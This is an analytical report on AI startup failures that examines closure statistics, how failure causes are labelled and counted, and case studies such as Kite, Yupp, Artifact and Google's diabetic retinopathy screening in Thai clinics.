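The 86% and 14.4% figures are not directly comparable because the first measures dollars and the second counts companies. Rounds of $100 million or more took 87.5% of all the money invested in US startups. The model developer Anthropic raised $65 billion in a single round, but it counts as only one of the companies that could close.

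Suppose 100 startups raise $1 billion in total, and ten of them are AI companies. One AI company raises $770 million and the other nine raise $10 million each, so AI companies have 86% of the money. Over the next year, two of the ten AI companies close, and so do nine of the 90 other startups. AI companies account for 18% of the closures, far below their share of the money, even though they closed at twice the rate of the other startups (20% compared with 10%).

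To tell whether AI startups fail more often, we would need the share of all startups that are AI companies. The table shows what a 14.4% share of closures would mean for different values of that number, if SimpleClosure's clients were typical of all closures.

| AI companies as a share of startups | Their closure rate compared with other startups |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 times as high |
| 14.4% | The same |
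| 20% | 0.7 times as high |
| 30% | 0.4 times as high |

SimpleClosure states in its 2025 report that AI is "not over-represented in shutdowns", but does not give what share of startups are AI companies. That share could easily be 20% or 30% among young startups and much smaller among older ones.

The trend in SimpleClosure's figures is also hard to interpret. AI's share of closures fell from 17.7% in 2024 to 15.9% in 2025, and then to 14.4%. During that second drop, the share for companies selling other software to businesses by subscription rose from 7.7% to 27.3%. A change that large suggests that SimpleClosure changed how it categorized its clients, which could also have moved some companies out of the AI category.

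The 2026 report also contradicts itself about the number of AI closures. Its introduction says the number is the lowest in the firm's history, but a later passage says AI's share of closures is shrinking "not because fewer AI companies are shutting down" but because closures elsewhere have grown. Without the totals, readers cannot tell which is right.

### Why young companies look healthy

Startups are more likely to close as they run out of money, and many AI startups have not reached that point. Half of the AI companies that SimpleClosure closed in early 2026 were founded in 2024 or later, and AI companies still operating are probably young too.

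A difference in age can have a large effect on closure rates. In the invented example below, AI startups and other startups have the same chance of closing at each age, but the AI startups are younger.

| Year of life | Chance of closing that year | AI startups | AI closures | Other startups | Other closures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2% | 600 | 12 | 200 | 4 |
| Second | 8% | 300 | 24 | 300 | 24 |
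| Third | 30% | 100 | 30 | 500 | 150 |
| All | | 1,000 | 66 | 1,000 | 178 |

The AI startups close at a rate of 6.6% and the others at 17.8%, but an AI startup is no safer than another startup of the same age. Two years later, about 540 of the 600 youngest AI startups would still be open and entering their third year. About 160 of them would close during that year, and the press might report a sudden collapse in AI even though the risk at each age had not changed.

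Age at closure misleads in the other direction, by making AI startups appear to fail sooner. SimpleClosure's AI clients closed at a median age of 2.30 years, against 3.78 for its other clients. But a company founded in 2024 could not have reached 3.78 years by June 2026, and AI startups that will close at four or five are not in the data yet. SimpleClosure expects the outcomes for AI companies now on their first runway to become clear over the next 24 to 36 months, or by mid-2029.

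A fairer test would take startups that raised seed rounds in the same quarter, divide them into AI companies and others, and compare the share of each group that had closed after two, three and four years. Walker's figures on Series A rounds follow groups of startups in this way, but they track further fundraising, not closures. None of the failure rates quoted for AI startups comes with evidence of such a comparison.

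### Was 2026 a record year?

Closures were already rising before 2026. Carta counted 966 in 2024, up 25.6% from 769 the year before. Digital Silk repeats the total but wrongly presents the 25.6% increase as the share of tracked companies that closed that year.

The evidence for a record number of closures in 2026 is weak. SimpleClosure handled more closures in the first half of the year than in the same months of 2025, but it does not publish the number. The increase could come from SimpleClosure winning new customers, even if the total across the country stayed the same. The company also cautions in its report that companies "aren't necessarily dying faster" than a year earlier.

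More than half of the business-software companies that SimpleClosure closed in early 2026 were founded before 2023, compared with one in five of the AI companies. According to its 2025 report, most companies that closed at the earliest funding stages were founded in 2021 or 2022, while those that closed after a Series A were mainly founded between 2017 and 2019. Closures after a Series A rose from about 6% of all closures in 2024 to 14% in 2025.

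Many of these companies raised money when interest rates were near zero and now face investors who expect faster growth from fewer staff. Only 24% of startups that raised a seed round of at least $1 million in 2023 had progressed beyond the seed stage, compared with 55% or more for the groups that raised in 2020 or earlier. The 2023 group has had less time to progress, which probably explains part of the gap.

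The AI boom may be adding to closures among companies that do not sell AI. Dori Yona, SimpleClosure's chief executive, says that startups not built around AI are struggling to raise money, and that some find it easier to close and start again. When a founder closes a software company and starts an AI company, AI startups look safer by comparison, because the closure raises the failure rate for software startups and the new company lowers the rate for AI startups while its money lasts.

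## Which causes are cited most, and how they are counted

Most figures on why startups fail come from a tally of causes. A researcher collects accounts of closures, gives each company one or more labels, such as "no market need" or "outcompeted", and counts the labels:

share of a cause = companies with that label ÷ companies with any label

Labelling the cause of a failure takes judgement. For example, the chief executive of Ollie, a family assistant, blamed competition for its failure to raise more money. One researcher might label Ollie "outcompeted" and another "ran out of cash". A third might use both labels and add "no market need", since Ollie had too few customers to satisfy investors.

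### CB Insights' three tallies

The best-known tallies come from CB Insights, a firm that sells data on private companies. The latest, *The top 9 reasons startups fail* (March 2026), covers 431 venture-backed startups that had publicly shut down since 2023. The firm read post-mortems, founder interviews and shutdown announcements, and identified causes for 385 of the companies. Of these, 70% had run out of capital, 43% had poor product-market fit, 29% had bad timing or faced a bad economy, and 19% had unsustainable unit economics, meaning that serving customers cost too much relative to what they paid.

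About two-thirds of the companies with poor product-market fit were at an early stage and never found a market. But according to CB Insights, 20 had reached a Series B or later because investors had mistaken early sales for a large market. One was Zume, which raised $446 million, switched from pizza-making robots to sustainable packaging and found no viable market for that either.

The 70% figure covers startups in many industries, not just AI. Healthcare and biotech, fintech, and food and agriculture account for 173 of the 431 companies, and some of those closed after a failed drug trial or a slump in demand for meat substitutes. The sample also leaves out companies that closed without an announcement, which seems to be how small AI tools usually end. The share of the 431 companies that ran out of capital could be anywhere from 63% to 73%, because 46 of them have no identified cause.

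*Why startups fail, according to their founders* (Griffith, 2014) reports that CB Insights' first tally, from 2014, used 101 post-mortem essays and ranked "no market need" first. Angel Capital Association's *Top 20 Reasons Startups Fail* reproduces a version that CB Insights published in September 2017, still based on 101 post-mortems, so some citations make the data look newer than they are. For *The Top 12 Reasons Startups Fail* (2021), CB Insights read 111 post-mortems written since 2018, and lack of cash narrowly ranked first.

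The table shows four causes that appear in all three tallies. The remaining 2014 figures come from Critical Case's *THE TOP 20 REASONS STARTUPS FAIL*, and the 2021 figures come from SmartCompany's *Startup founders give 12 reasons they think ventures fail*.

| Cause | 2014 | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran out of cash | 29% | 38% | 70% |
| No market need or poor fit | 42% | 35% | 43% |
| Pricing, costs or unit economics | 18% | 15% | 19% |
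| Bad timing | 13% | 10% | 29% |

Some of these shifts come from relabeling. In 2014 CB Insights had a separate label for startups that found no financing or interested investors, which covered 8% of the companies. By 2021 it had merged this label with running out of cash. The merged label would have covered between 29% and 37% of the 2014 companies, depending on how many had both problems, so the rise to 38% may be as small as one percentage point. In 2021 the merged label led "no market need" by only about three companies. In the first two tallies, "bad timing" meant a product that launched too early or too late, but by 2026 it included the state of the economy.

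Merging labels cannot explain the jump to 70%. Money became harder to raise after 2021, and CB Insights also used different sources. A founder who writes an essay about a failure usually tries to explain it, whereas a company that publishes a short shutdown announcement may say only that it could not raise another round. Both changes would push the figure up, but the published percentages do not show how much each contributed.

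### More labels, higher percentages

Loot Drop, a website that lists failed startups and suggests ways to rebuild them, ranks the causes very differently from CB Insights' 2021 tally, where "poor product" was ninth, at 8%. Loot Drop ranks product problems first, at 85.6%, followed by competition at 82.7% and pricing or costs at 62.6%. Running out of cash is sixth, at 45.4%, and lack of market need is ninth, at 36.2%.

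Loot Drop counts 792 companies with product problems, which implies a total of about 925. Its ten percentages add up to 534%, so it gives the average company more than five causes of failure. The same calculation gives about three per company for CB Insights in 2014 and just under two in 2021.

Dividing by the total number of labels makes the comparison fairer. Product problems make up 16% of Loot Drop's labels and 4% of CB Insights' in 2021, so the ratio between them falls from nearly eleven to about four. Loot Drop's product label is also broader, covering quality, technology and ease of use. The site also uses AI to help analyse news reports, funding data and founders' statements, and a model used to look for faults in a failed product will probably find some, whether or not they caused the company to fail.

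Loot Drop warns founders that more than 40% of startups fail because of "no market need", but the figure in its own table is 36.2%. The warning is closer to CB Insights' figure.

Running out of money accounts for a smaller share of failures when each company is allowed only one cause. BriefGlance's *Founders Face AI Threat as Startup Failure Realities Endure* describes a survey by the startup studio Wilbur Labs, in which 25% of founders in 2026 named running out of money as the primary reason for failure, down from 38% in 2023. This is compatible with CB Insights' 70%, because many founders who ran out of money would name something else as the main reason. *Why Most Startups Fail* reports that Failory interviewed founders of more than 80 failed startups and blamed marketing for 56% of the failures and finance for only 16%. Failory's categories add up to 100%, so it apparently counted each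 failure once.

### The same post-mortems with different labels

Cantamessa, Gatteschi and colleagues (2018), in *Startups’ Roads to Failure*, studied 214 post-mortems from CB Insights' collection and a similar website, Autopsy.io. They adapted a model that aviation investigators use to classify accidents. The model covers how people interact with equipment, procedures, surroundings and one another. Their version has 26 labels in five groups, and each company could receive several of the labels.

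The most common cause was a missing or wrong business model, at 35%. A lack of business development (finding customers and increasing sales) followed at 28%, then running out of cash at 21% and a lack of product-market fit at 18%.

CB Insights had ranked "no market need" first, at 42%, using accounts from the same collection. The samples are not identical, but the labels probably explain much of the difference. A startup that CB Insights would file under "no market need" could be listed under "few customers", "no traction", "wrong positioning" or "no product/market fit" in the later study. Weak demand then ranks lower because its cases are spread over several labels, even if it is just as common.

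Cantamessa and colleagues also compared companies by age. A bad business model appeared in 24% of those that closed within a year and 44% of those that closed in their second or third year. The youngest group had only about 30 companies, so the 24% represents around seven of them.

The study relies on what founders chose to publish and includes no interviews. It leaves out founders who wrote nothing, as well as investors, employees and customers who might have disagreed. Social media was the largest industry in the sample, with 27 companies, and AI was not a separate category.

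### What people who build AI say

Two interview studies cover AI directly, but they look at projects rather than companies. RAND identified five root causes of failure from 65 interviews with data scientists and engineers. The table lists them with examples from ITPro's *Why are so many AI projects destined for failure?*.

| Root cause | Example |
|---|---|
| People misunderstand or miscommunicate the problem | Managers want the most profitable price, but the engineers build a model that finds the price with the most sales |
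| The organisation lacks suitable data | An online shop records what customers click on, but not what else was on the screen |
| The team cares more about new technology than the problem | Managers ask for AI where a few if-then rules would work |
| The infrastructure is inadequate | A model works in tests but is incompatible with the company's live systems |
| The problem is too hard for AI | Leaders expect too much after hearing sales pitches |

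RAND found that the first cause was the most common. But Gradient Flow's *The Reality Check* points out that most of the interviewees were engineers without management roles, which may have exaggerated leaders' failures. Executives might have blamed engineers for not understanding the business. RAND's study also leaves out the investors and customers who decide whether an AI startup survives.

A startup's sales pitch may have raised a customer's expectations too high, or the customer's poor data may have ruined a pilot that would have worked elsewhere. In a post-mortem, the founder could describe either case simply as a lost sale.

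For *Failure of AI projects* (2022), Westenberger, Schuler and Schlegel interviewed six people in early 2021: a team leader in plant engineering, a software founder, a consultant, a software developer, and an engineer and a middle manager from the car industry. They stopped when new interviews no longer produced new ideas, and counted only problems that interviewees explicitly linked to failure. They identified 12 factors in five categories: unrealistic expectations, unsuitable uses, organisational constraints, a lack of key resources and technological problems.

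Three of the six blamed a lack of expertise. Otherwise the study gives little idea of how common each factor is, which it did not aim to measure. It includes only one founder and no one whose main role was investing in AI or buying it, and it predates ChatGPT.

The two studies disagree about infrastructure. RAND counts it as a root cause, while Westenberger and colleagues conclude that infrastructure and data management seem less important for failure than earlier research on AI projects suggested, perhaps because teams can fix such problems as they arise. They list a lack of training data as a cause, though. RAND's larger sample deserves more weight on this point, because Westenberger and colleagues had only six interviewees, and it is weak evidence that none of them complained about infrastructure.

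### Immediate and underlying causes

An immediate cause is the last thing that makes a company unable to continue, and an underlying cause is an earlier condition that led to it. A tally that lists both together can make running out of cash and having a bad product look like separate explanations, when a bad product often leads to running out of cash.

In its 2021 report, CB Insights uses Starsky Robotics, a startup that developed self-driving trucks, as an example of a mistimed product. It quotes Starsky's chief executive, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, who blamed timing "more than anything else". He still believed in Starsky's approach, but said investors lost interest in the field when promised breakthroughs in AI failed to appear.

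Starsky's closure has several possible labels, depending on how far back the cause is traced. The company could not continue without new money, so it "ran out of cash". Investors were losing interest in self-driving trucks, which makes the cause "bad timing". Their interest fell because the technology had progressed more slowly than the industry had promised, which is close to RAND's fifth cause, a problem too hard for AI. Starsky needed investors because its income presumably did not cover its costs, which suggests a "flawed business model".

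All of these causes can be true at once. One way to judge which matters most is to ask what would have happened without each one. Another funding round would have kept Starsky open longer, but the company would have needed yet another unless its technology or income improved in the meantime. Faster progress in AI might have brought back investors and made the trucks easier to sell, so slow progress is a better candidate for the underlying cause. However, this relies on the founder's own account, and founders have reasons to prefer causes outside their control.

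CB Insights gives a similar account of Daqri, which made augmented-reality headsets. Daqri struggled against richer competitors, benefited for a while from investors' excitement about the field, and closed in 2019 when that excitement faded, having spent more than $250 million. The report uses Daqri as its example of running out of cash and Starsky as its example of bad timing, though either company could have illustrated either cause.

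SmartCompany reports that CB Insights' founder, Anand Sanwal, has said that running out of cash always means there was another problem with the founder, the team, the business or the product. It is usually sensible to look for such a problem, but "always" is too strong. Startups that raised a Series A in 2022 were much less likely to reach a Series B than those that raised one in 2020, and some of them probably had businesses that investors would have funded two years earlier.

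Not every startup closes for lack of money. Doughbies, a cookie-delivery company, shut down because its team wanted to do something else, although it was making a 12% net profit.

Tallies also don't record the order of events. Cantamessa and colleagues used software to find labels that tended to occur together, and it linked running out of cash and poor fit to a bad business model. The paper calls the first two "ancestors" of the third. If "ancestors" meant causes, running out of cash would lead to a bad business model, but elsewhere the paper describes running out of cash as a consequence of other problems. *A long road down*, by Olsen, Kouki-Block and colleagues, takes a more promising approach, using more than 200 post-mortems to identify critical events and the phases of failure.

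### Which causes are specific to AI

Some problems come from the way AI works. Westenberger and colleagues note that a team can measure a model's accuracy only after building it, so the team may spend most of its budget before learning that the model makes too many mistakes for the job. Model updates can also change results that customers relied on, and products built on another company's model are exposed to that company's price changes.

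General tallies have no labels for these problems. The table shows where some of them would probably go in CB Insights' 2021 list.

| What happens to the AI startup | Likely label |
|---|---|
| Computing each answer costs more than the customer pays | Pricing or cost issues |
| The maker of the underlying model adds the same feature | Got outcompeted |
| The model works in demonstrations but makes too many errors in use | Poor product |
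| A copyright owner sues over the training data | Regulatory or legal challenges |

An AI startup can fail for a reason that few other startups face and still be indistinguishable from other failures in the data. For example, a rise in "pricing or cost issues" could come from expensive computing or from founders charging too little.

Other causes that people associate with AI also occur outside it. Engineers can misunderstand what a manager wants when they build any kind of software. Excited investors also funded meat substitutes and digital collectibles in 2021 and 2022, and CB Insights describes startups in both fields that closed when the expected market did not appear. "No market need" was already the most cited cause in 2014, eight years before ChatGPT, when few of the startups writing post-mortems sold products that depended on AI.

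## Products that people tried but did not pay for

Many startups that closed for lack of "market need" had plenty of users. A new AI ability attracts people who want to see it work, especially if it is free. The founders and investors take the growing user count as a sign of demand, so the company hires engineers to improve the product and plans to charge for it later. When it does, most users leave or stay on the free version, and the company now has salaries to pay.

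Some very small products attracted users but could not keep them. In Pedersen's *RIP RubberDuck*, the maker of a learning platform for software engineers recalls that a few viral videos brought in many users, but few stayed, and the runway kept shrinking. Prepto.Tech helped people practise for job interviews. In *Killing Prepto.Tech*, gurachek writes that some visitors completed a first session but almost none came back, and reports never finding a good reason for an unemployed engineer to pay when ChatGPT was free.

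One session is enough to satisfy curiosity. Demand comes from a problem that keeps returning and that someone will spend money to solve.

### What half a million free users are worth

Suppose an AI product has 500,000 free users and 1% of them agree to pay $10 a month:

500,000 × 1% × $10 × 12 = $600,000 a year

If the company has 15 employees who cost an average of $150,000 a year each, including taxes and benefits, its payroll is $2.25 million. The subscriptions cover about a quarter of that. The table shows how the result changes with the share of users who pay.

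| Share of users who pay | Subscribers | Revenue per year | Share of payroll covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2,500 | $300,000 | 13% |
| 1% | 5,000 | $600,000 | 27% |
| 2% | 10,000 | $1.2 million | 53% |
| 3.75% | 18,750 | $2.25 million | 100% |
| 5% | 25,000 | $3 million | 133% |

Doubling the number of free users raises revenue as much as doubling the share who pay, but free users can be expensive. If each of the 500,000 users costs the company 10 cents a month in computing, the total is $600,000 a year, which would use up everything the 1% pay.

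### Kite

The user and staff numbers in this example come from Kite, an assistant that suggested code while a developer typed. The other numbers are assumptions. Adam Smith founded Kite in San Francisco in 2014. According to Quartz's *This startup learned the hard way*, when Kite raised $4 million in 2016, Smith was still working out the business model but promised that the basic product would always be free. Kite did not launch a paid product for professional developers until May 2020. A version for companies followed in February 2021, according to DevClass' *Kite AI coding pulled down to earth*.

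Smith announced Kite's closure in November 2022 (Silicon Republic, *AI-assisted coding start-up Kite sunsets after failing to take flight*, 2022), but the software had been "temporarily unavailable" since at least June 2021. In his farewell post, he wrote that Kite built its team, then its product, then its user base, and left revenue until last. It reached 500,000 monthly active developers with almost no marketing, but they would not pay for it.

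Smith says Kite reached product-market fit in 2019, but that overstates its success, because people would not pay for the product. Kite had half a million monthly active users years after its launch, so people were more than curious about it and liked it enough to use it for free.

Developers use coding tools, but their employers often pay for them. Smith concluded that individual developers do not buy tools, and that their managers buy only distinct new capabilities. Kite offered to make developers 18% faster at writing code, but that did not persuade enough managers to buy it.

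Writing code 18% faster is a smaller benefit than the 18% gain in overall productivity that DevClass considers more than enough to justify paying. Suppose a developer writes code for a third of an eight-hour day and spends the rest reading code, testing it and sitting in meetings. Writing 18% faster saves about 24 minutes, or 5% of the day. For an employer who spends $150,000 a year on that developer, the time is worth about $7,600, far more than a $120 subscription. But the employer's salary bill stays the same, and a manager can't easily tell whether the developer used the 24 minutes for work. A tool that does something new is easier to justify. Kite eventually found one, a way to search a company's code, but Smith wrote that after seven years the team was too tired to pursue it.

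Kite also used its user numbers to sell to companies. In a press release for the company version, Kite said that more than 400,000 developers trusted it, including engineers at 35% of the Fortune 500 (175 companies). One engineer with a free download was enough for a company to count. The figure shows that Kite had a possible sales contact at each company, but not that any of the companies wanted to buy.

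Developers disagreed about Smith's diagnosis. DevClass quotes one who loves the code editor IntelliJ, which their employer pays for, but would switch to a free alternative from Microsoft if they had to pay for it themselves. This supports Smith's view that Kite had the wrong buyer. Another developer paid for many tools but would not have paid for Kite, because it only slightly improved a task that wasn't painful to begin with, which suggests that the product wasn't good enough.

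DevClass adds that Kite may have given away too much for too long, since the free version had most of the features. Quartz reported that Kite had also angered programmers in 2017 by slipping promotional content and data tracking into open-source apps. This may have made some companies wary of buying from Kite, but it can't have put off developers in general, because most of the user growth that Smith describes came later.

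### Yupp

Yupp, which launched in June 2025, showed users two or more AI models' answers to the same question and asked which they preferred. It planned to make money by selling the results to the companies that build the models, rather than by charging users. SiliconANGLE's *Yupp launches with $33M to build crypto-incentivized AI evaluation platform* (2025) reports that users earned credits for their feedback and could spend them on more AI use or exchange them for money. In a launch post that appears in Bankless' *Train to Earn*, co-founder Pankaj Gupta promised that even the most powerful paid models would be free on Yupp.

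Yupp started with $33 million in seed money from investors including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean. Within weeks, its own chief scientist, Jimmy Lin, was running a research office in Waterloo, Canada, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professor Jimmy Lin, AI researcher and Yupp chief scientist* (2025). The service eventually attracted 1.3 million users.

A user count is especially weak evidence of demand when a company pays its users, as Yupp did. Some people presumably came for the free access to expensive models, and some for the money. Failory's *Paid to Use AI* argues that comparing models is interesting once, and that people then want a single system that works. It cites "Help Me Choose", a feature Yupp added for people who were tired of comparing answers. This is a reasonable guess, but figures on how many users returned would be better evidence.

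Yupp closed in March 2026, nine months after its launch. According to Infinity Compliance, Gupta said that Yupp had several AI labs as paying customers, but that its core product had not gained enough traction and the industry was moving from models that answer questions to agents that use tools and carry out tasks. He decided to return the remaining money to investors, saying it was best to admit early that something was not working.

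Gupta's explanation is less convincing because one of Yupp's rivals grew quickly. Arena, formerly LMArena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Like Yupp, it lets people compare models for free and sells evaluations to AI labs. It launched its first paid service in September 2025, and by December customers were spending at a rate of more than $30 million a year, according to an LMArena press release. The rate had reached $100 million by June 2026, although The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) cautions that customers pay for what they use and have no subscription to renew. IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026) ("Arena's valuation nearly doubles in just 10 months") reports that investors valued Arena at $3.1 billion in October.

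A market therefore existed when Yupp closed. Arena also adapted to agents by adding a mode for ranking them and, later, a ranking based on whether models take actions nobody asked for.

Arena had started two years before Yupp, and AI labs were already citing its rankings when they launched new models. Design Arena, a newer company, is a closer comparison. According to Sacra's *Design Arena*, the company launched in July 2025 with about 3,000 users, approached businesses in September and signed its first major lab soon afterwards. Sacra estimates that by July 2026 the company's revenue was running at $60 million a year, mostly from a few labs. Design Arena won its first big customer with far fewer users than Yupp's 1.3 million, so the labs were probably not paying for a large number of users. Failory suggests that labs found Yupp's data useful but not essential, and increasingly relied on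 people with doctorates and other specialists.

### Artifact

Kevin Systrom and Mike Krieger, the founders of Instagram, launched Artifact in 2023 as a news app that used AI to choose and summarise articles. Journalists praised it, and both Apple and Google featured it in their app stores, according to Engadget's *Instagram's founders are shutting down Artifact, their year-old news app*. The Decoder's *AI-curated news app Artifact shuts down after one year* reports that the founders expanded it from a personalised news feed into an app with user profiles, posts and voting. In January 2024 they announced that they would close it.

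Neowin's *Instagram cofounders news app Artifact is shutting down* quotes a statement by Artifact cofounder Kevin Systrom, who wrote that a core group of users loved the app, but the market opportunity was not "big enough to warrant continued investment in this way". He added that startups often ignore this, and that deciding earlier to shut down is better for everyone.

People can like a product without using it much. HeyDingus' *Artifact Shuts Down Just as I Was Getting Into It* calls the news app Artifact one of the best of its kind, though its writer had not opened the app every day. Free news apps usually depend on advertising, which requires many people to visit often.

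Whether a market is "not big enough" also depends on what the owners want. If 20,000 people had paid $5 a month for Artifact, it would have made $1.2 million a year. That could support a team of five, but it would hold little interest for a venture fund. Artanis (2026), a startup that made tools for experts building AI applications, gave a similar reason for closing in June 2026. It had not found product-market fit in 26 months, no longer expected to become a "venture-scale" company, and chose to return its investors' money. Artanis also blamed its weakness at finding customers, so its market may have been larger than it reached.

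### No market, too early, or not good enough

AI coding tools became a large business within a few years of Kite's closure, although *With Kite's demise, can generative AI for code succeed?* had said the failure did not bode well for other companies trying to sell them. By March 2026, most AI coding tools charged per user or sold a monthly usage allowance by subscription, according to Lazzaro (2026), in *How cutting out product management enabled Kilo to compete*. Tools that build software from plain-language descriptions drew billions of dollars in venture funding that year, writes Faisal (2026), in *Rocket.new to Shut Down on December 31 After $40-50 Million Fundraise Collapses*.

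The lack of paying customers did not mean that nobody would ever pay for AI coding help. Smith had offered another explanation, that Kite was "10+ years too early". That was a good estimate if he was counting from Kite's founding in 2014, but far too pessimistic if he was counting from 2022. He said that even the best models of the time did not understand the structure of code, including relevant parts outside the passage a developer was working on, and that a reliable tool might cost more than $100 million to build. Codeium, a later entrant, offered something close to what Smith had found missing. According to MIT News, it based its suggestions on a developer's entire codebase.

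A startup has no market if people would not pay even for a version that worked well. It is too early if people would pay for a good version but nobody can build one yet at a reasonable cost. Its product is not good enough if competitors can already sell a better one. A founder sees few paying customers in all three cases, but other evidence can help tell them apart.

| Evidence | No market | Too early | Not good enough |
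|---|---|---|---|
| Retention | People leave even when the product works | People stay for the few tasks it does well | People leave for a competitor |
| Willingness to pay | Customers spend little on the problem in any form | Customers pay for other solutions, such as human labour | Customers pay a competitor |
| Later entrants | They fail even with better technology | They succeed once the technology improves | Competitors succeed with the same technology |

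Kite seems to have failed mostly because it was too early. It kept its users, and later companies sold similar tools once models had improved. But those companies may also have had better prices, salespeople and timing, so their success doesn't show that Kite would have survived with a better model. It might still have failed because it tried to charge too late and had trouble reaching the right buyer.

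Yupp looks more like a product that was not good enough for its buyers, because Arena and Design Arena were selling to AI labs in the same months. Artifact is harder to classify because Systrom described a small market rather than no market. Without figures on how often people returned or what they would have paid, it is impossible to say whether a better app would have found a larger market.

A large market does not protect every company in it, so the fate of later entrants is also easy to misread. CodeParrot, which turned website designs into code, closed by July 2025 despite some early success, according to Entrepreneur India's *YC-Backed AI Startup CodeParrot Shuts Down After Struggles With Growth* (2025). Rocket.new, which built apps from written descriptions, is due to close at the end of 2026. Someone who looked only at these two might still have thought AI coding was a bad business.

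Being early can also give a startup an advantage that it later loses. NeuroPixel, founded in 2020, made images for fashion catalogues when general AI models did this badly. Failory's *Too Early to AI* reports that general models had caught up by late 2025, and NeuroPixel stopped its services in April 2026. Kite, by contrast, had closed before better technology created its market.

Founders can ask for payment early, which Kite did not do, rather than wait to see how later entrants fare. A refusal, though, applies only to the current product. They can also find out what customers already spend on the same problem. Arena's chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, says it competes "for the same dollar" as companies that hire people to judge and correct AI models' work. One of them, Mercor, had revenue running at more than $1 billion a year by early 2026, so the labs had a budget for human feedback.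 Verb, which lets people sell data about their phone use, also expects AI labs to be its biggest buyers, but earlier attempts to pay consumers for personal data struggled to catch on, according to Axios' *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training* (2026).

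## Products that did not fit the way people worked

The person who buys an AI product for an organisation is often not the one who has to use it. A hospital director may like a demonstration and pay for a trial, but the nurses may go back to their old method within a month. The startup then loses the customer at renewal, even if the product does what the sales team promised.

Staff who don't use an AI tool usually have a practical reason. A tool that removes one step from their work can add others, because somebody has to give it data, check its answers and deal with the cases it can't handle.

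### Four minutes saved, five minutes added

Suppose a hospital clerk writes letters asking insurers to approve treatments, and the hospital buys an AI tool that drafts them.

| Step | By hand | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Find the patient's details | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Write the letter, or enter the details and wait for a draft | 6 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Check the draft against the patient's record | None | 5 minutes |
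| Total | 10 minutes | 11 minutes |

The drafting tool saves four minutes of writing per letter but adds five minutes of checking, so a clerk who handles 40 letters a day would finish 40 minutes later. The checking takes this long because clerks who didn't write the letter don't know where each fact came from and have to look up every date and dosage.

A more accurate model may not help. The next table covers 100 letters, on the assumption that a wrong letter takes an hour to correct if it reaches the insurer and no extra time if the clerk catches it first.

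| Letters with errors | Letters checked | Writing time saved | Checking time | Time lost to missed errors | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | All 100 | 400 minutes | 500 minutes | 0 | −100 minutes |
| 1 | All 100 | 400 minutes | 500 minutes | 0 | −100 minutes |
| 5 | 20, at random | 400 minutes | 100 minutes | 240 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 1 | 20, at random | 400 minutes | 100 minutes | 48 minutes | 252 minutes |

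Cutting the errors from five to one saves no time if the clerk still checks every letter, but it saves more than three hours if the clerk checks only one in five.

Clerks who expect to be blamed for a wrong letter will keep checking every letter unless a manager accepts the risk of checking fewer. Sometimes the manager should not accept that risk. If each missed error took ten hours to fix instead of one, checking only one letter in five would lose three hours per 100 letters, even with the better model.

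### Expert systems that worked and fell out of use

Companies ran into this problem long before today's AI. In the 1980s they bought or built expert systems, which applied hand-written rules to decisions that normally needed a specialist. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, used a telephone survey to find out what had become of the commercial applications in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 companies had stopped using most of them, though about a third were still thriving.

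Gill concluded that the systems generally failed because users did not accept them, the developers left, or the organisation's priorities changed, rather than because they missed their technical or economic targets. Some systems also never moved from development to routine maintenance, which they needed because somebody had to rewrite the rules whenever the facts behind them changed. Many suppliers failed too, including makers of Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran some of this software. Forecasters had put the market at $4 billion, but it turned out to be about a tenth of that size.

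The finding about technical performance is weaker than it looks. The systems came from a catalogue of commercial applications, which would have left out most projects that had already failed technically. People who had worked on a system may also have found it easier to blame management than their own software. But these biases cannot explain why so many systems in the catalogue were out of use five years later.

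### One photograph in a Thai clinic

The best-documented modern case is Google's software for detecting diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes, around 200 retina specialists and a target of screening 60% of patients a year, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Meeting that target would have required 13,500 screenings a year for each specialist. The software could detect the disease in a photograph of the eye with more than 90% accuracy and, in principle, give a result in under ten minutes.

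*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) reports what happened when nurses used the system. The researchers visited 11 clinics regularly over eight months, watched screenings and interviewed staff. The lead researcher worked for Google, which makes the unflattering findings more credible.

The table follows one patient's photograph through a clinic before the software arrived and during the trial.

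| Question | Before | With the software |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the image come from? | A nurse photographs the eye | A nurse photographs the eye, but the software needs a clear image |
| Who sends it? | The nurse emails a batch that may cover several weeks | The nurse uploads it while the patient waits |
| Who reads it? | The nurse looks first, and a distant specialist decides | The software recommends what to do, and a specialist reads the image again |
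| What if it is unclear? | The specialist judges what can be seen | The software gives no result, and the patient has to visit a specialist |
| When does the patient hear? | Usually one to two weeks after the batch goes out | Within minutes, if the connection is good |

The software removed a long wait. MIT Technology Review reports that the old process took up to ten weeks, which is plausible if a photograph sat in a batch for several weeks before a specialist saw it.

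The new steps caused trouble in the clinics. Google had trained the software on high-quality scans and designed it to reject poor ones, but nurses were photographing patients quickly, often in bad light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing photographs. Others were frustrated at having to refer patients whose eyes looked healthy to them.

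A high accuracy figure can hide this problem. Suppose 100 people are screened, ten of them need a specialist, and the software cannot read the photographs of 20, including two of the ten. The other 18 will travel to a specialist unnecessarily. Among the 72 healthy people with readable photographs, a false-alarm rate of 5% would send about four more. Rejected photographs would cause more than four times as many unnecessary trips as wrong readings, but an accuracy test on readable photographs would count only the wrong readings.

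Slow internet connections added to the delays. One nurse said that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that the clinic got through only ten in the first two hours. Patients who had taken a day off work had to wait for results that were meant to be instant.

Beede and colleagues report that several nurses hoped to use the software to back up their own readings, which doctors tended to dismiss, and to get better at judging the images. A nurse who had screened 1,000 patients on her own became much faster with it.

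During the study, Google's team changed the procedure so that specialists reviewed unreadable photographs alongside the patient's records before the patient had to travel (Beede, 2020, *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*). This spared patients some unnecessary trips, but it gave work back to the specialists, whose shortage was the reason for using the software.

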